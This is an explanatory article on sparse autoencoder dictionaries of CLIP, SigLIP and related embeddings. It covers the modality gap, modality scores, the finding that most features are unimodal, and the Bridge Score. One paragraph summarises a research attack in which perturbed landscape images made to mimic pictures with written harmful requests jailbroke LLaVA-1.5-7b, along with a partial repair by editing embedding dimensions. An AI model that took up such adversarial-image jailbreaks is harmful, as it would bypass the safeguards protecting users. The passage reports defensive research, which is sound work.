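# Unimodal and cross-modal features in sparse dictionaries of CLIP embeddings

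## What are CLIP's shared space, the modality gap and a sparse dictionary?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings share one space, so a computer can compare a photograph directly with a sentence. People use CLIP to search photo collections with a typed description or to sort images into categories named in ordinary words. Many later models copy its design.

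The several hundred numbers in a CLIP embedding are hard to interpret. One approach is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and each entry is a feature. People can often name a feature ("dog", "snow") by looking at the inputs that activate it. In 2025, researchers trained such dictionaries on CLIP and related models and found that most features activate only on images or only on text. This was surprising, for reasons that depend on how CLIP learns, how far apart images and captions lie in its space, and what a sparse autoencoder optimises.

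### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map into the shared space, and the model then scales the result to length 1. In ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, the shared space has 512 dimensions and the image encoder splits a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 equals their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

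OpenAI's team describe the training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Their first plan was to have the model write out each caption, but this learned slowly, and they settled on an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of captions, work out which belongs with which. A batch holds 32,768 pairs. Every image meets every caption, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training raises the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lowers that of all the others. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for that of its caption and $N$ for the number of pairs. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is then, for the images,

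$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$. A second formula swaps the roles of images and captions, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two formulas.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. CLIP learns it during training, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value as 1/100. At that value, the formula multiplies every cosine by 100 before taking the exponential, so a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a rival's is about 148 times as probable. If all 32,767 rivals in a batch had the same cosine, the right caption would need a lead of about 0.10 to have half of the probability and 0.15 to have 99 per cent.

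CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between image–caption cosines, so subtracting 0.2 from every cosine in a batch would leave it unchanged. A photograph and its caption therefore need not be close together in absolute terms. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.30 gives a very low loss if the mismatched pairs are near 0.15.

Two relatives of CLIP come up repeatedly in this literature. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which learns to classify each image–caption combination as matching or not, independently of the others in the batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a multilingual successor, SigLIP2, with further training objectives and more varied data.

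### How far apart images and captions lie

Liang and colleagues took 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and found that CLIP places the images and texts in two completely separate regions of the space. They named this the modality gap, a modality being a kind of input such as image or text. Models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences showed it too. They attributed the gap to the random starting weights of the two encoders and to a training loss that preserves the separation, but others have since disputed or extended this explanation. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, still find a strong gap in almost all existing models.

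Researchers usually measure the modality gap by the difference in means, which is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, computed it for six models on three datasets. These were a million random pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web; COCO; and ImageNet, a set of object photographs for which they generated about 80 descriptions per class. OpenCLIP, in the table, is an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on LAION data. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the right match ranked first among the 256 candidates in a batch.

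| Model | Difference in means, LAION | Difference in means, COCO | Difference in means, ImageNet | Wasserstein distance, LAION | Recall@1, LAION | Recall@1, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
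| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

What does 0.72 mean for vectors of length 1? Every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1. Two of them can be at most 2 apart, and two at right angles are 1.41 apart. The averages themselves lie inside the sphere, since averaging many different directions gives something shorter than any one of them, and this makes the raw distance hard to interpret. Squaring it helps:

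$$\|\mu_I-\mu_T\|^2=\overline{\cos}_{II}+\overline{\cos}_{TT}-2\,\overline{\cos}_{IT}$$

Here $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the average image and text embeddings, and the terms on the right are the average cosines between two random images, between two random texts, and between a random image and a random text. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION the left side is 0.52, so two random inputs of the same modality are on average 0.26 more similar, in cosine, than a random image and a random text. The figure is 0.58 for SigLIP2 and 0.13 for the smaller OpenCLIP model. A matching pair needs a cosine only about 0.15 higher than mismatched pairs to nearly satisfy CLIP's loss. A photograph of a dog can therefore easily be closer to a photograph of a lorry than to its own caption. The model can still pick out the right caption from thousands, because it only compares captions with one another.

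The last columns support this. SigLIP has a far larger gap on COCO than the larger OpenCLIP model, 1.04 against 0.75, but the two match captions equally well. SigLIP2's 0.36 on LAION is unusual, but on COCO it does as well as either. Model size doesn't determine the size of the gap either. For a set of models trained on CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million web images, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports a difference in means that falls fairly steadily as either encoder grows. In the table, by contrast, CLIP's difference barely changes with model size on LAION, and OpenCLIP's increases.

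Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers square the distance. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) does, which would turn 0.72 into 0.52. Liang and colleagues at one point give the formula for the squared distance but call it the Euclidean distance, though their figure of 0.82 for CLIP on COCO agrees with the unsquared value in the table.

The difference in means leaves out much of how image and text embeddings differ. Another test is linear separability, meaning whether one flat boundary can put all the images on one side and all the texts on the other. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell CLIP's image embeddings from its text embeddings, and it was right every time. They then centred each modality by subtracting the average image from every image and the average text from every text. This makes the difference in means zero, and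 the classifier's accuracy dropped to 0.50, which is chance level.

A second test, based on neighbourhoods instead of averages, still detected the gap after centring. It measures the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image, then finds the cut-off distance that best separates texts from images. This told them apart correctly 100 per cent of the time before centring and 99 per cent after it. The two clouds now share a centre but still have different shapes, with images spread out along some directions and captions along others. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) also distinguishes a shift of the centre from the rest of the distribution.

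Capturing the whole difference requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance in the table is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to form the other, for a chosen measure of distance. Its values are not directly comparable with the difference in means. For three of the six models they are smaller, which is impossible with ordinary distance, because the average distance moved must be at least the distance between the means. Dhimoïla and colleagues presumably used another measure, perhaps one minus the cosine, which they use elsewhere in the paper to match features. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) prefers the energy distance, which compares the average distance between an image and a text with the average distances within each modality. It is small when the two distributions are similar and grows as they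 differ. The gap was also present by this measure in every pretrained CLIP variant the study tested, and retrieval performance alone did not account for it.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes an embedding apart

Dictionary learning rests on the assumption that each embedding is, near enough, a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock:

$$x\approx\hat{x}=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the features' directions. The $z_i$ are their activations, which together make up the sparse code, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues used eight features for every dimension of the space and aimed for about 20 active features per input. With more features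 than dimensions, the same embedding can be written in many ways. Requiring that only a few features be active is supposed to pick out a sensible one.

A toy example has three dimensions and three features: "dog" $=(1,0,0)$, "snow" $=(0,1,0)$ and "photograph" $=(0,0,1)$. A photograph of a dog in the snow has embedding $(0.60, 0.64, 0.48)$. The caption "a husky" has embedding $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$, which is mostly "dog" with a little "snow". Both embeddings have length 1.

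The encoder first multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, which gives one raw score per feature. A real encoder learns its own weights. In the toy example, the weights are the feature directions themselves and the offset is zero, so the raw scores are the coordinates, which are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.48 for the photograph and 0.96, 0.28 and 0 for the caption.

A selection rule then determines which scores to keep as activations. ReLU, the oldest rule in common use, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. Here it keeps all five positive scores, which gives a perfect reconstruction but hardly any sparsity. The training loss for ReLU autoencoders therefore includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that this penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including the ones worth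 keeping. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best value for "dog" in the caption falls from 0.96 to 0.91, because the lower value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest scores for each input and setting the others to zero, an idea that goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The person training the network sets $k$ directly. With $k=2$, the photograph keeps its scores for "snow" and "dog" but not "photograph", while the caption keeps both of its scores.

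BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $Bk$ largest scores across a whole batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. With both toy inputs in one batch and $k=2$, it keeps four of the five scores and drops the caption's 0.28 for "snow", which leaves the photograph with three features and the caption with one. Inputs in the same batch therefore compete for slots, and images compete with captions if the batch contains both. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this competition, so an input's code no longer depends on the rest of the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

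The decoder then multiplies each surviving feature by its activation and adds the results. For the photograph under TopK, this gives $0.60\,(1,0,0)+0.64\,(0,1,0)=(0.60, 0.64, 0)$. The reconstruction loss is the squared length of the difference between the embedding and its reconstruction, here $0.48^2=0.23$.

| Rule | Photograph's code (dog, snow, photograph) | Caption's code (dog, snow, photograph) | Total squared error |
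|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 0.60, 0.64, 0.48 | 0.96, 0.28, 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | 0.60, 0.64, 0 | 0.96, 0.28, 0 | 0.23 |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$ | 0.60, 0.64, 0.48 | 0.96, 0, 0 | 0.08 |

Training repeats these steps over the whole dataset, adjusting the encoder's weights and the feature directions to reduce the average error. With TopK, each input's error updates only the features selected for that input.

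Sparse dictionaries reconstruct real embeddings decently but far from perfectly. With about 20 active features per input on CLIP, Dhimoïla and colleagues explained 69 per cent of the variance using ReLU and 78 per cent using either TopK or BatchTopK. Matching pursuit, a rule that picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reached 86 per cent. Papadimitriou and colleagues, who did not test matching pursuit, chose BatchTopK because it did slightly better than the other rules and was easier to train.

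### The missing "dog" feature

In the toy example, the "dog" feature fires on both the photograph and the caption, and a separate feature records that one input is a photograph. One would expect roughly the same of a real dictionary. CLIP is trained to make the embedding of a dog photograph more similar to the embedding of "a dog" than to that of any other caption, so the two embeddings ought to share a direction for dogs, and a dictionary of thousands of features has plenty of room for it. The modality gap does not obviously prevent this, because a few features meaning "this is an image" or "this is text" could absorb the offset between the average image and text embeddings and leave the concept features shared.

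Papadimitriou and colleagues instead found that in the dictionaries they trained on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 (a vision-language model that learns by prediction rather than by matching pairs), almost every feature fired almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes the same pattern in standard sparse autoencoders, where images and captions activate separate sets of features even though their embeddings align, and calls these "split dictionaries". *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that embeddings that match across modalities produce sparse codes that match poorly. The reconstruction loss does not measure this mismatch, because it scores each embedding separately and has no term for which image belongs with which caption.

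## How many dictionary features respond to only one modality?

Few features fire on only one modality, so counting unimodal features requires a rule for which ones qualify. A feature that fires on ten thousand photographs and three captions is effectively an image feature, but one that fires on ten thousand photographs and three thousand captions is harder to classify. Papadimitriou and colleagues and Dhimoïla and colleagues both use a modality score, which runs from 0 for a feature that fires only on text to 1 for a feature that fires only on images. They compute it slightly differently, which changes how some features are classified.

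### Two versions of the modality score

Papadimitriou and colleagues run the image embeddings through the sparse autoencoder and average the activation of feature $i$ over all of them, zeros included. They do the same with the text embeddings. The modality score is the image average as a share of the two averages together:

$$m_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_I[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_T[z_i]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over images and $\mathbb{E}_T$ the average over texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues square each activation before averaging:

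$$m_i^{\mathrm{sq}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I[z_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}_I[z_i^2]+\mathbb{E}_T[z_i^2]}$$

They prefer squares because they assume that a concept truly shared by images and text should have the same mean squared activation in both.

Suppose a feature fires on 10 per cent of images with an activation of 0.5 and on 5 per cent of captions with an activation of 0.2. Its mean activation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on images and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 on captions, so the first formula gives 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. Its mean squared activation is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 on images and 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 on captions, so the second formula gives 0.025/0.027, or about 0.93. The table adds three more invented features.

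| Fires on images | Fires on captions | Score from mean activation | Score from mean squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at 0.5 | 5% at 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10% at 0.5 | 5% at 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% at 0.5 | 10% at 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10% at 0.5 | 0.1% at 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The two formulas give the same score when a feature differs between the modalities only in how often it fires, as in the second row. They give different scores when it also differs in how strongly it fires, because squaring exaggerates that difference. The first and third features have the same score under one formula and different scores under the other.

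Both formulas average activations within each modality before comparing them. COCO, for example, has about five captions per photograph, so if the score summed activations instead, a feature with the same average activation on photographs and captions would look like a text feature.

The score measures which modality a feature fires on, not what the feature means. A feature that fires only on captions mentioning bananas scores 0, even though bananas also appear in photographs. A feature that fires on every caption, regardless of topic, but on no images also scores 0.

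### Where to draw the line

Counting unimodal features requires a cut-off score. Papadimitriou and colleagues set none and show the whole distribution of scores. Dhimoïla and colleagues count features with scores between 0.05 and 0.95 as shared, or "bimodal", and the rest as unimodal.

This is a wide band. A feature counts as unimodal for images only when its mean squared activation on images is more than 19 times its mean squared activation on captions. That means firing about 4.4 times as strongly on images if it fires equally often on both, or 19 times as often on images if it fires equally strongly on both. The first feature in the table counts as shared under either formula (0.83 or 0.93), although most people would probably call it an image feature. The third feature also scores 0.83 under the first formula, but it scores 0.96 under the second and counts as unimodal there.

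Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the exact cut-off matters little because most features score close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95, for example, reclassifies only the few features that score between those values. They also recomputed one of their main results, the share of image–caption matching that runs through shared features, over the full range of cut-offs and found that it was not very sensitive to the choice.

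Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching image–caption pairs to choose the 0.05 cut-off. An image-only feature should not fire on captions, so two image-only features should never fire together on a matching pair, one on the image and the other on its caption. The same goes for two text-only features. As the definition of "unimodal" becomes looser, some supposedly image-only features fire on captions, and these combinations begin to appear. They set the cut-off before such combinations account for a noticeable part of the link between images and captions.

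This is a sensible way to choose, but the claim that the cut-off hardly matters depends on the scores forming three clusters. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe standard dictionaries, which lack their extra training term that rewards sharing, as a "diffuse mixture" of unimodal and shared features, so the cut-off could matter more there. In a dictionary with many features like the first one in the table, the wide band would give a high count of shared features and a narrow one, say 0.2 to 0.8, would give a low count.

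### The same pattern in four models

Papadimitriou and colleagues computed the score for every feature in their dictionaries for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained the dictionaries the same way for each model, with BatchTopK and the 600,000 COCO embeddings.

For each model they drew two histograms of the scores. The first counts every feature once, and in all four models its highest peaks are at 0 and 1, with some features gathered around 0.5. The second weights each feature by its energy (its mean activation over the dataset). Its peaks at 0 and 1 are much more pronounced, and almost all of the energy belongs to features that fire nearly exclusively on one modality.

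Counting features equally and weighting them by energy can give very different results. Suppose a dictionary has ten features. Nine are rare, each with an energy of 0.001 and a score of 0.5, and the tenth has an energy of 0.1 and a score of 1. By count, only 10 per cent of the features are unimodal. Weighted by energy, the figure is 0.1/0.109, or 92 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the unweighted one describes the set of features in the dictionary, while the weighted one describes how the dictionary represents a typical embedding.

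Papadimitriou and colleagues give no exact share for either histogram. They write that "the majority of concepts" are single-modality in the first, and that "almost all of the energy" is in single-modality features in the second. In a shorter account for the website of Harvard's Kempner Institute, they write that nearly all high-energy features serve a single modality, again without a percentage. The paper's introduction states that almost all features are single-modality, without mentioning weighting. The histograms support "almost all" when features are weighted by energy, but "most" is safer for a plain count. The team released the trained dictionaries, so anyone could compute a share after choosing a cut-off.

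Chance could explain part of the first histogram, because a feature that fires on only a few inputs may fire on a single modality by accident. If images and captions are equally numerous and a feature is equally likely to fire on either, a feature that fires on three inputs has a 25 per cent chance of firing on only one modality, which gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. With six inputs the chance is about 3 per cent, and with twenty it is negligible. If chance were the main cause, the peaks should shrink when rare features are given little weight, but they grow.

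The weighted histogram has a different weakness. Any feature that only marks an input as an image or as text fires on nearly every input of that modality, which gives it an extreme score and high energy. A few such features could produce much of the weighted peaks even if every concept feature were shared. They don't account for all the energy, since Papadimitriou and colleagues give "red" and "two women" as typical of the content that high-energy features capture. But the paper does not report how the energy divides between features that mark the modality and features that stand for a concept, which matters more for the puzzle of the missing "dog" feature than the overall share does.

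The four models agree even though CLIP and SigLIP are trained with different loss functions, so the split does not depend on the exact form of the loss. But all four dictionaries used the same selection rule and the same captioned photographs, so the result could differ with another rule or dataset. Dhimoïla and colleagues changed both, using matching pursuit and LAION data, and reported a mixture.

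### Retraining from different starting weights

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries because their initial weights are random. If the unimodal features were accidents of a particular run, we could learn little about CLIP-like models from them. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, using different random seeds.

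Comparing two dictionaries takes some care, because the order of the features is arbitrary, and feature 17 in one run may correspond to feature 3,002 in another. The team used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, to match each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the total similarity was as large as possible. Their stability measure is the average similarity of the matched directions:

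$$\text{stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of features, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are directions in the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ is a pairing. A value of 1 means the second run found the same directions as the first.

Stability averaged 0.16 over pairs of runs, which is very low. However, the top 512 features by energy, one eighth of the dictionary, account for about 99 per cent of the total activation. Matching only the top 512 from each run gave a stability of 0.92.

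If 512 features, one eighth of the 4,096, match at 0.92, they contribute 0.115 to the overall average similarity. This leaves about 0.045 for the other 3,584, whose own average can then be no more than about 0.05. The rarely used features in one run therefore have practically no counterpart in the next. An average feature in the top 512 also has nearly 700 times the energy of an average feature outside it.

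Rare features are not necessarily meaningless. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many respond to something coherent but uncommon, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A yak feature improves an SAE's reconstruction very little, so whether the SAE learns one depends on luck. This weakens the histogram that counts every feature once, because seven eighths of that count comes from features that would mostly be replaced by others in a second run. The histogram may well keep the same shape from run to run, but the published tests don't settle this because they compare directions, not modality scores.

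Dhimoïla and colleagues measured reproducibility on CLIP by the average distance between dictionaries trained with different seeds, where lower is better. BatchTopK was the worst of the six kinds of dictionary they compared, at 0.33, against 0.31 for TopK and 0.07 for ReLU. These figures are consistent with the low overall stability on SigLIP2, though the two measures are not interchangeable. A reproducible dictionary need not be a correct one, and this caution also applies to the high stability of the top 512. A method that always split "dog" into the same image feature and text feature would have perfect stability. The value of 0.92 shows that the energetic features are not accidents of the random seed, but they could still be products of the method.

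### Changing the balance of images and text

The split may also reflect the mix of images and text used to train the autoencoder. A dictionary trained mostly on images is likely to use most of its features for images. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, ranging from five images per text to five texts per image.

A larger share of text in the training data produced more text features, and a larger share of images produced more image features. The most energetic features of both kinds barely changed with the mixture. Even when five-sixths of the training inputs were images, the dictionary learned the main text features.

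The evidence for this is visual and comes from maps the team made for SigLIP2, SigLIP and CLIP. They plotted the features with UMAP, a method that lays out high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible, and coloured each feature by its modality score. The balance of colours shifts with the mixture when all dots are the same size, but when dot size follows energy, the large dots keep similar positions. The team did not publish a stability figure for the mixtures like the 0.92 for seeds, so it is hard to say how closely the energetic features agree between, for example, the 5:1 and 1:5 dictionaries.

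A plain count would therefore be of little use without knowing the mixture of images and captions in the training data. If 60 per cent of a dictionary's features were text-only, that figure would partly reflect the training data. Shares of energy should depend less on the mixture, since the high-energy features persist when it changes. They still depend on it somewhat, because energy is averaged over the whole dataset, and text features receive more weight when captions greatly outnumber images.

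All seven mixtures come from COCO, so they differ in the proportion of photographs to captions but not in the kind of photograph or the style of caption. The training loss also ignores which caption belongs to which image in every mixture. The test makes data imbalance an unlikely cause of the split, but it doesn't show whether an autoencoder that used the pairing would find shared features.

### A classification of CLIP's own dimensions

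A second group sorted CLIP's features by modality independently, with a different measure and mostly on a different object. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, did not begin with a dictionary. Their "features" are, for the most part, the individual dimensions of the CLIP embedding, that is, the numbers in the list themselves. For each dimension $d$ they take a matching image and caption, with embeddings $x_i$ and $y_i$, and compute what share of the combined size comes from the image. Then they average over many pairs:

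$$R_d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_{i,d}|}{|x_{i,d}|+|y_{i,d}|}$$

They call this the modality dominance score and computed it on about 15,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. Like the modality score, it runs from 0 for text to 1 for images. Unlike the modality score, it uses absolute values, because the dimensions of an embedding can be negative, and it takes a ratio for each pair and then averages the ratios, instead of averaging first and then taking one ratio.

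Yan and colleagues then sort the dimensions into three categories using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores. A dimension is text-dominant if its score is below $\mu - \sigma$, image-dominant if it is above $\mu + \sigma$, and cross-modal otherwise. These categories are relative, so even if every dimension scored between 0.49 and 0.51, the rule would still label some image-dominant and others text-dominant.

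They checked the categories on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. They set all the dimensions in one category to zero and trained a simple classifier on the remaining dimensions, once for images and once for text, using samples from COCO. As a control, they removed an equal number of dimensions at random. With nothing removed, accuracy was 0.776 on images and 0.713 on text.

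| Dimensions removed | Number | Image accuracy | Image accuracy, random removal | Text accuracy | Text accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominant | 426 | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.710 |

As expected, removing image-dominant dimensions hurts image classification more than removing random ones, and removing text-dominant dimensions hurts text classification more. But these differences are small, 0.7 percentage points for images and 1.0 for text, and both kinds of removal lower accuracy on both tasks. Image accuracy falls from 0.776 to 0.760 without the text-dominant dimensions, so those dimensions evidently carry some image information too.

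The three category counts add up to 1,024, so they appear to cover every dimension, with 42 per cent image-dominant, 54 per cent text-dominant and only 4 per cent cross-modal. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Yan and colleagues call the cross-modal features the majority. The counts also cannot come from the stated rule, which puts the cut-offs one standard deviation ($\sigma$) either side of the mean. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared distances of 1,024 scores from their mean add up to $1024\sigma^2$. But if 554 scores lie at least $\sigma$ below the mean and only 426 lie more than $\sigma$ above it, the smallest possible total is about $1200\sigma^2$, because the scores above the mean have to balance those below. Some other cut-off must have produced the table, or the labels or counts contain a mistake. For scores that follow a bell curve, the stated rule would put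 about 68 per cent in the cross-modal category and 16 per cent in each of the others, which would at least fit the word "majority". The 4 per cent is therefore not usable evidence that CLIP has few shared features.

Even a reliable count of dimensions would not show how many dictionary features respond to only one modality. Nearly every dimension of an embedding is non-zero for every input, so no dimension can be zero on all captions, as an image-only dictionary feature is. A high score means that a dimension tends to be larger for images. Yan and colleagues describe the scores in CLIP as a spectrum that leans towards images, not as two peaks.

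One of their applications shows how loose the connection with modality can be. They altered harmless landscape pictures until the embeddings resembled those of pictures with a harmful request written on them, then used the altered pictures to attack LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about images. The attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time. They then tried to repair the pictures by moving their embeddings towards that of a harmless picture in a limited number of dimensions, the same number for each category. The success rate fell to 63 per cent when they repaired image-dominant dimensions, 54 per cent with random dimensions, 35 per cent with cross-modal ones and 25 per cent with text-dominant ones. The categories clearly differ in content, but the text-dominant dimensions mattered most even though the inputs were pictures, perhaps because the harm was in written words.

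Yan and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, the part of their work closest to that of Papadimitriou and colleagues. It used TopK with 32 active features per input and was trained on about 2.9 million CC3M pairs. It had 1,024 features, the same as the number of embedding dimensions, while Papadimitriou and colleagues used 4,096. Yan and colleagues describe the underlying model as ViT-B/32 "with ResNet50", but these are two different CLIP models, and the 1,024 dimensions fit ResNet50.

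With a sparse code, the dominance score is undefined on most pairs. At most 32 of 1,024 features are active for each input, so a given feature is usually inactive for both the image and the caption, and the ratio is zero divided by zero. With those pairs left out, the feature that fires on 10 per cent of images at 0.5 and 5 per cent of captions at 0.2 scores 0.68 if it fires on images and captions independently. It scores 0.86 if it fires only on captions whose image also activates it. The modality score is 0.83 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which image goes with which caption.

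They report that the sparse features have the most balanced distribution of scores among the four models they compared, and lean less towards images than CLIP's own dimensions. They plot this distribution but do not give the size of each category for the sparse autoencoder, so the plot doesn't provide a second estimate of how many dictionary features are unimodal.

One test gives a rough indication that the autoencoder separates the modalities more cleanly than CLIP's own dimensions do. It took the 20 images and the 20 texts that most activated each feature and used a separate embedding model to measure how similar the items in each group were. One measure was the share of pairs in a group that were more alike than a random pair. If the categories are meaningful, image-dominant features should score higher than text-dominant ones on images and lower on text. For CLIP's own dimensions, both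 differences had the wrong sign, with the image-dominant group 0.7 percentage points lower on images and the text-dominant group 6.9 points lower on text. For the autoencoder's features, both had the right sign, with advantages of 3.0 points on images and 1.6 on text. These margins are small, and they come from a dictionary with no more features than CLIP has dimensions.

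## What does a bridge between two features show?

CLIP can match a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog" even if the photograph activates one dictionary feature and the caption activates another. The cosine between the two embeddings can be high if the two features point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs of features that link images and captions in this way and introduced the Bridge Score to measure them.

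### Scoring a pair of features

To score features $i$ and $j$, take every matching image and caption, multiply the activation of $i$ on the image by the activation of $j$ on the caption, and average the products. Then multiply this average by the cosine between the two feature directions:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its caption, and the average is over matching pairs. The first factor is large when the two features often fire strongly on the same pair, and the second is large when they point in similar directions. The score is 0 for features that always fire together but are at right angles, and for nearly parallel features that never fire on the same pair.

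A bridge is a link between two features, not a type of feature. Bridge scores form a matrix with a row for each feature's activations on images and a column for each feature's activations on captions. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and one feature can have high scores with many others. A shared feature can form a bridge with itself, because it fires on both the image and the caption and its cosine with itself is 1. If every feature were perfectly unimodal, every feature's score with itself would be zero and every bridge would join an image feature to a text feature.

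An example dictionary has two image features, one for dogs and one for boats, and two text features for the same subjects. The image features fire at 0.8 and the text features at 0.5. The dataset has four image-caption pairs: two dog photographs with captions about dogs, one boat photograph with a caption about a boat, and one photograph of a dog on a boat whose caption mentions only the dog.

The two dog features fire together on three of the four pairs, so their average product is 3/4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30. The two boat features fire together once, which gives 0.10. The boat image feature and the dog text feature also fire together once, on the last pair. Suppose that features for the same thing have a cosine of 0.5 and features for different things a cosine of 0.1. With image features as rows, text features as columns and dogs first, the bridge scores are

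$$\begin{pmatrix}0.30&0\\0.10&0.10\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0\\0.01&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The strongest bridge joins the two dog features. The boat image feature has a weak bridge to the dog text feature because a dog and a boat once appeared in the same photograph.

### What the scores add up to

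The Bridge Score is more than a convenient product, because the scores in the matrix add up to a meaningful quantity. The autoencoder reconstructs an image as $\hat{x}=\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$ and its caption as $\hat{y}=\sum_j z_j(y)\,d_j$. Multiplying out their dot product gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}=\sum_{i,j}z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Averaging over matching pairs turns each term into a Bridge Score, so

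$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}\big]=\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

In the example, the first three image-caption pairs each have a dot product of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. The fourth has a dot product of 0.24 because the boat image feature adds a little to the dog image feature's contribution. The four dot products average 0.21, which is also the sum of the four scores. Each score is thus one feature pair's contribution to the average similarity between an image and its caption.

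This holds only if the second factor is the dot product of the directions, which equals their cosine only when both have length 1. Some autoencoders add a constant vector to every reconstruction, which produces extra terms that the matrix leaves out. The sum describes the reconstructions, not CLIP's own embeddings, so it misses any similarity the autoencoder failed to capture.

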